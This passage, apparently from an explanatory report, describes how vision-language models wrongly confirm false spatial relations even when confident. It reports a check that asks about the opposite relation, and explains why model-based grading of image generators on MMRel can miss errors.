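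Uncertainty is also an unreliable warning, because models can be confident about false relations in a picture. Liu and colleagues discarded the fifth of answers in which each model was least confident. Among the remaining questions about false statements, InternVL3.5-8B still answered "yes" to 95%. Their alternative is to ask about the opposite relation as well. If a model answers "yes" to the cup being left of the plate and gives an even stronger "yes" to its being on the right, the software treats the first answer as suspect. With the same number of answers withheld, this lowered the share of false statements answered "yes" from 95% to 80% for InternVL, from 73% to 55% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 17% to 15% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The check is most useful for models that answer "yes" too readily, and it works only for relations with a clear opposite, which covered 57% of the statements in that test.

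### Drawing a stated relation

Image generators have the reverse task of drawing a relation described in words. Researchers can check the results automatically by having a vision-language model answer questions about each picture, but that model may make the same kind of error as the generator. On the DALL-E pictures in MMRel, the five small models tested by Qin and colleagues answered only 68% to 72% of the questions about actions correctly. A model like that could accept a picture of a man riding his bike when the prompt asked for a man walking it.
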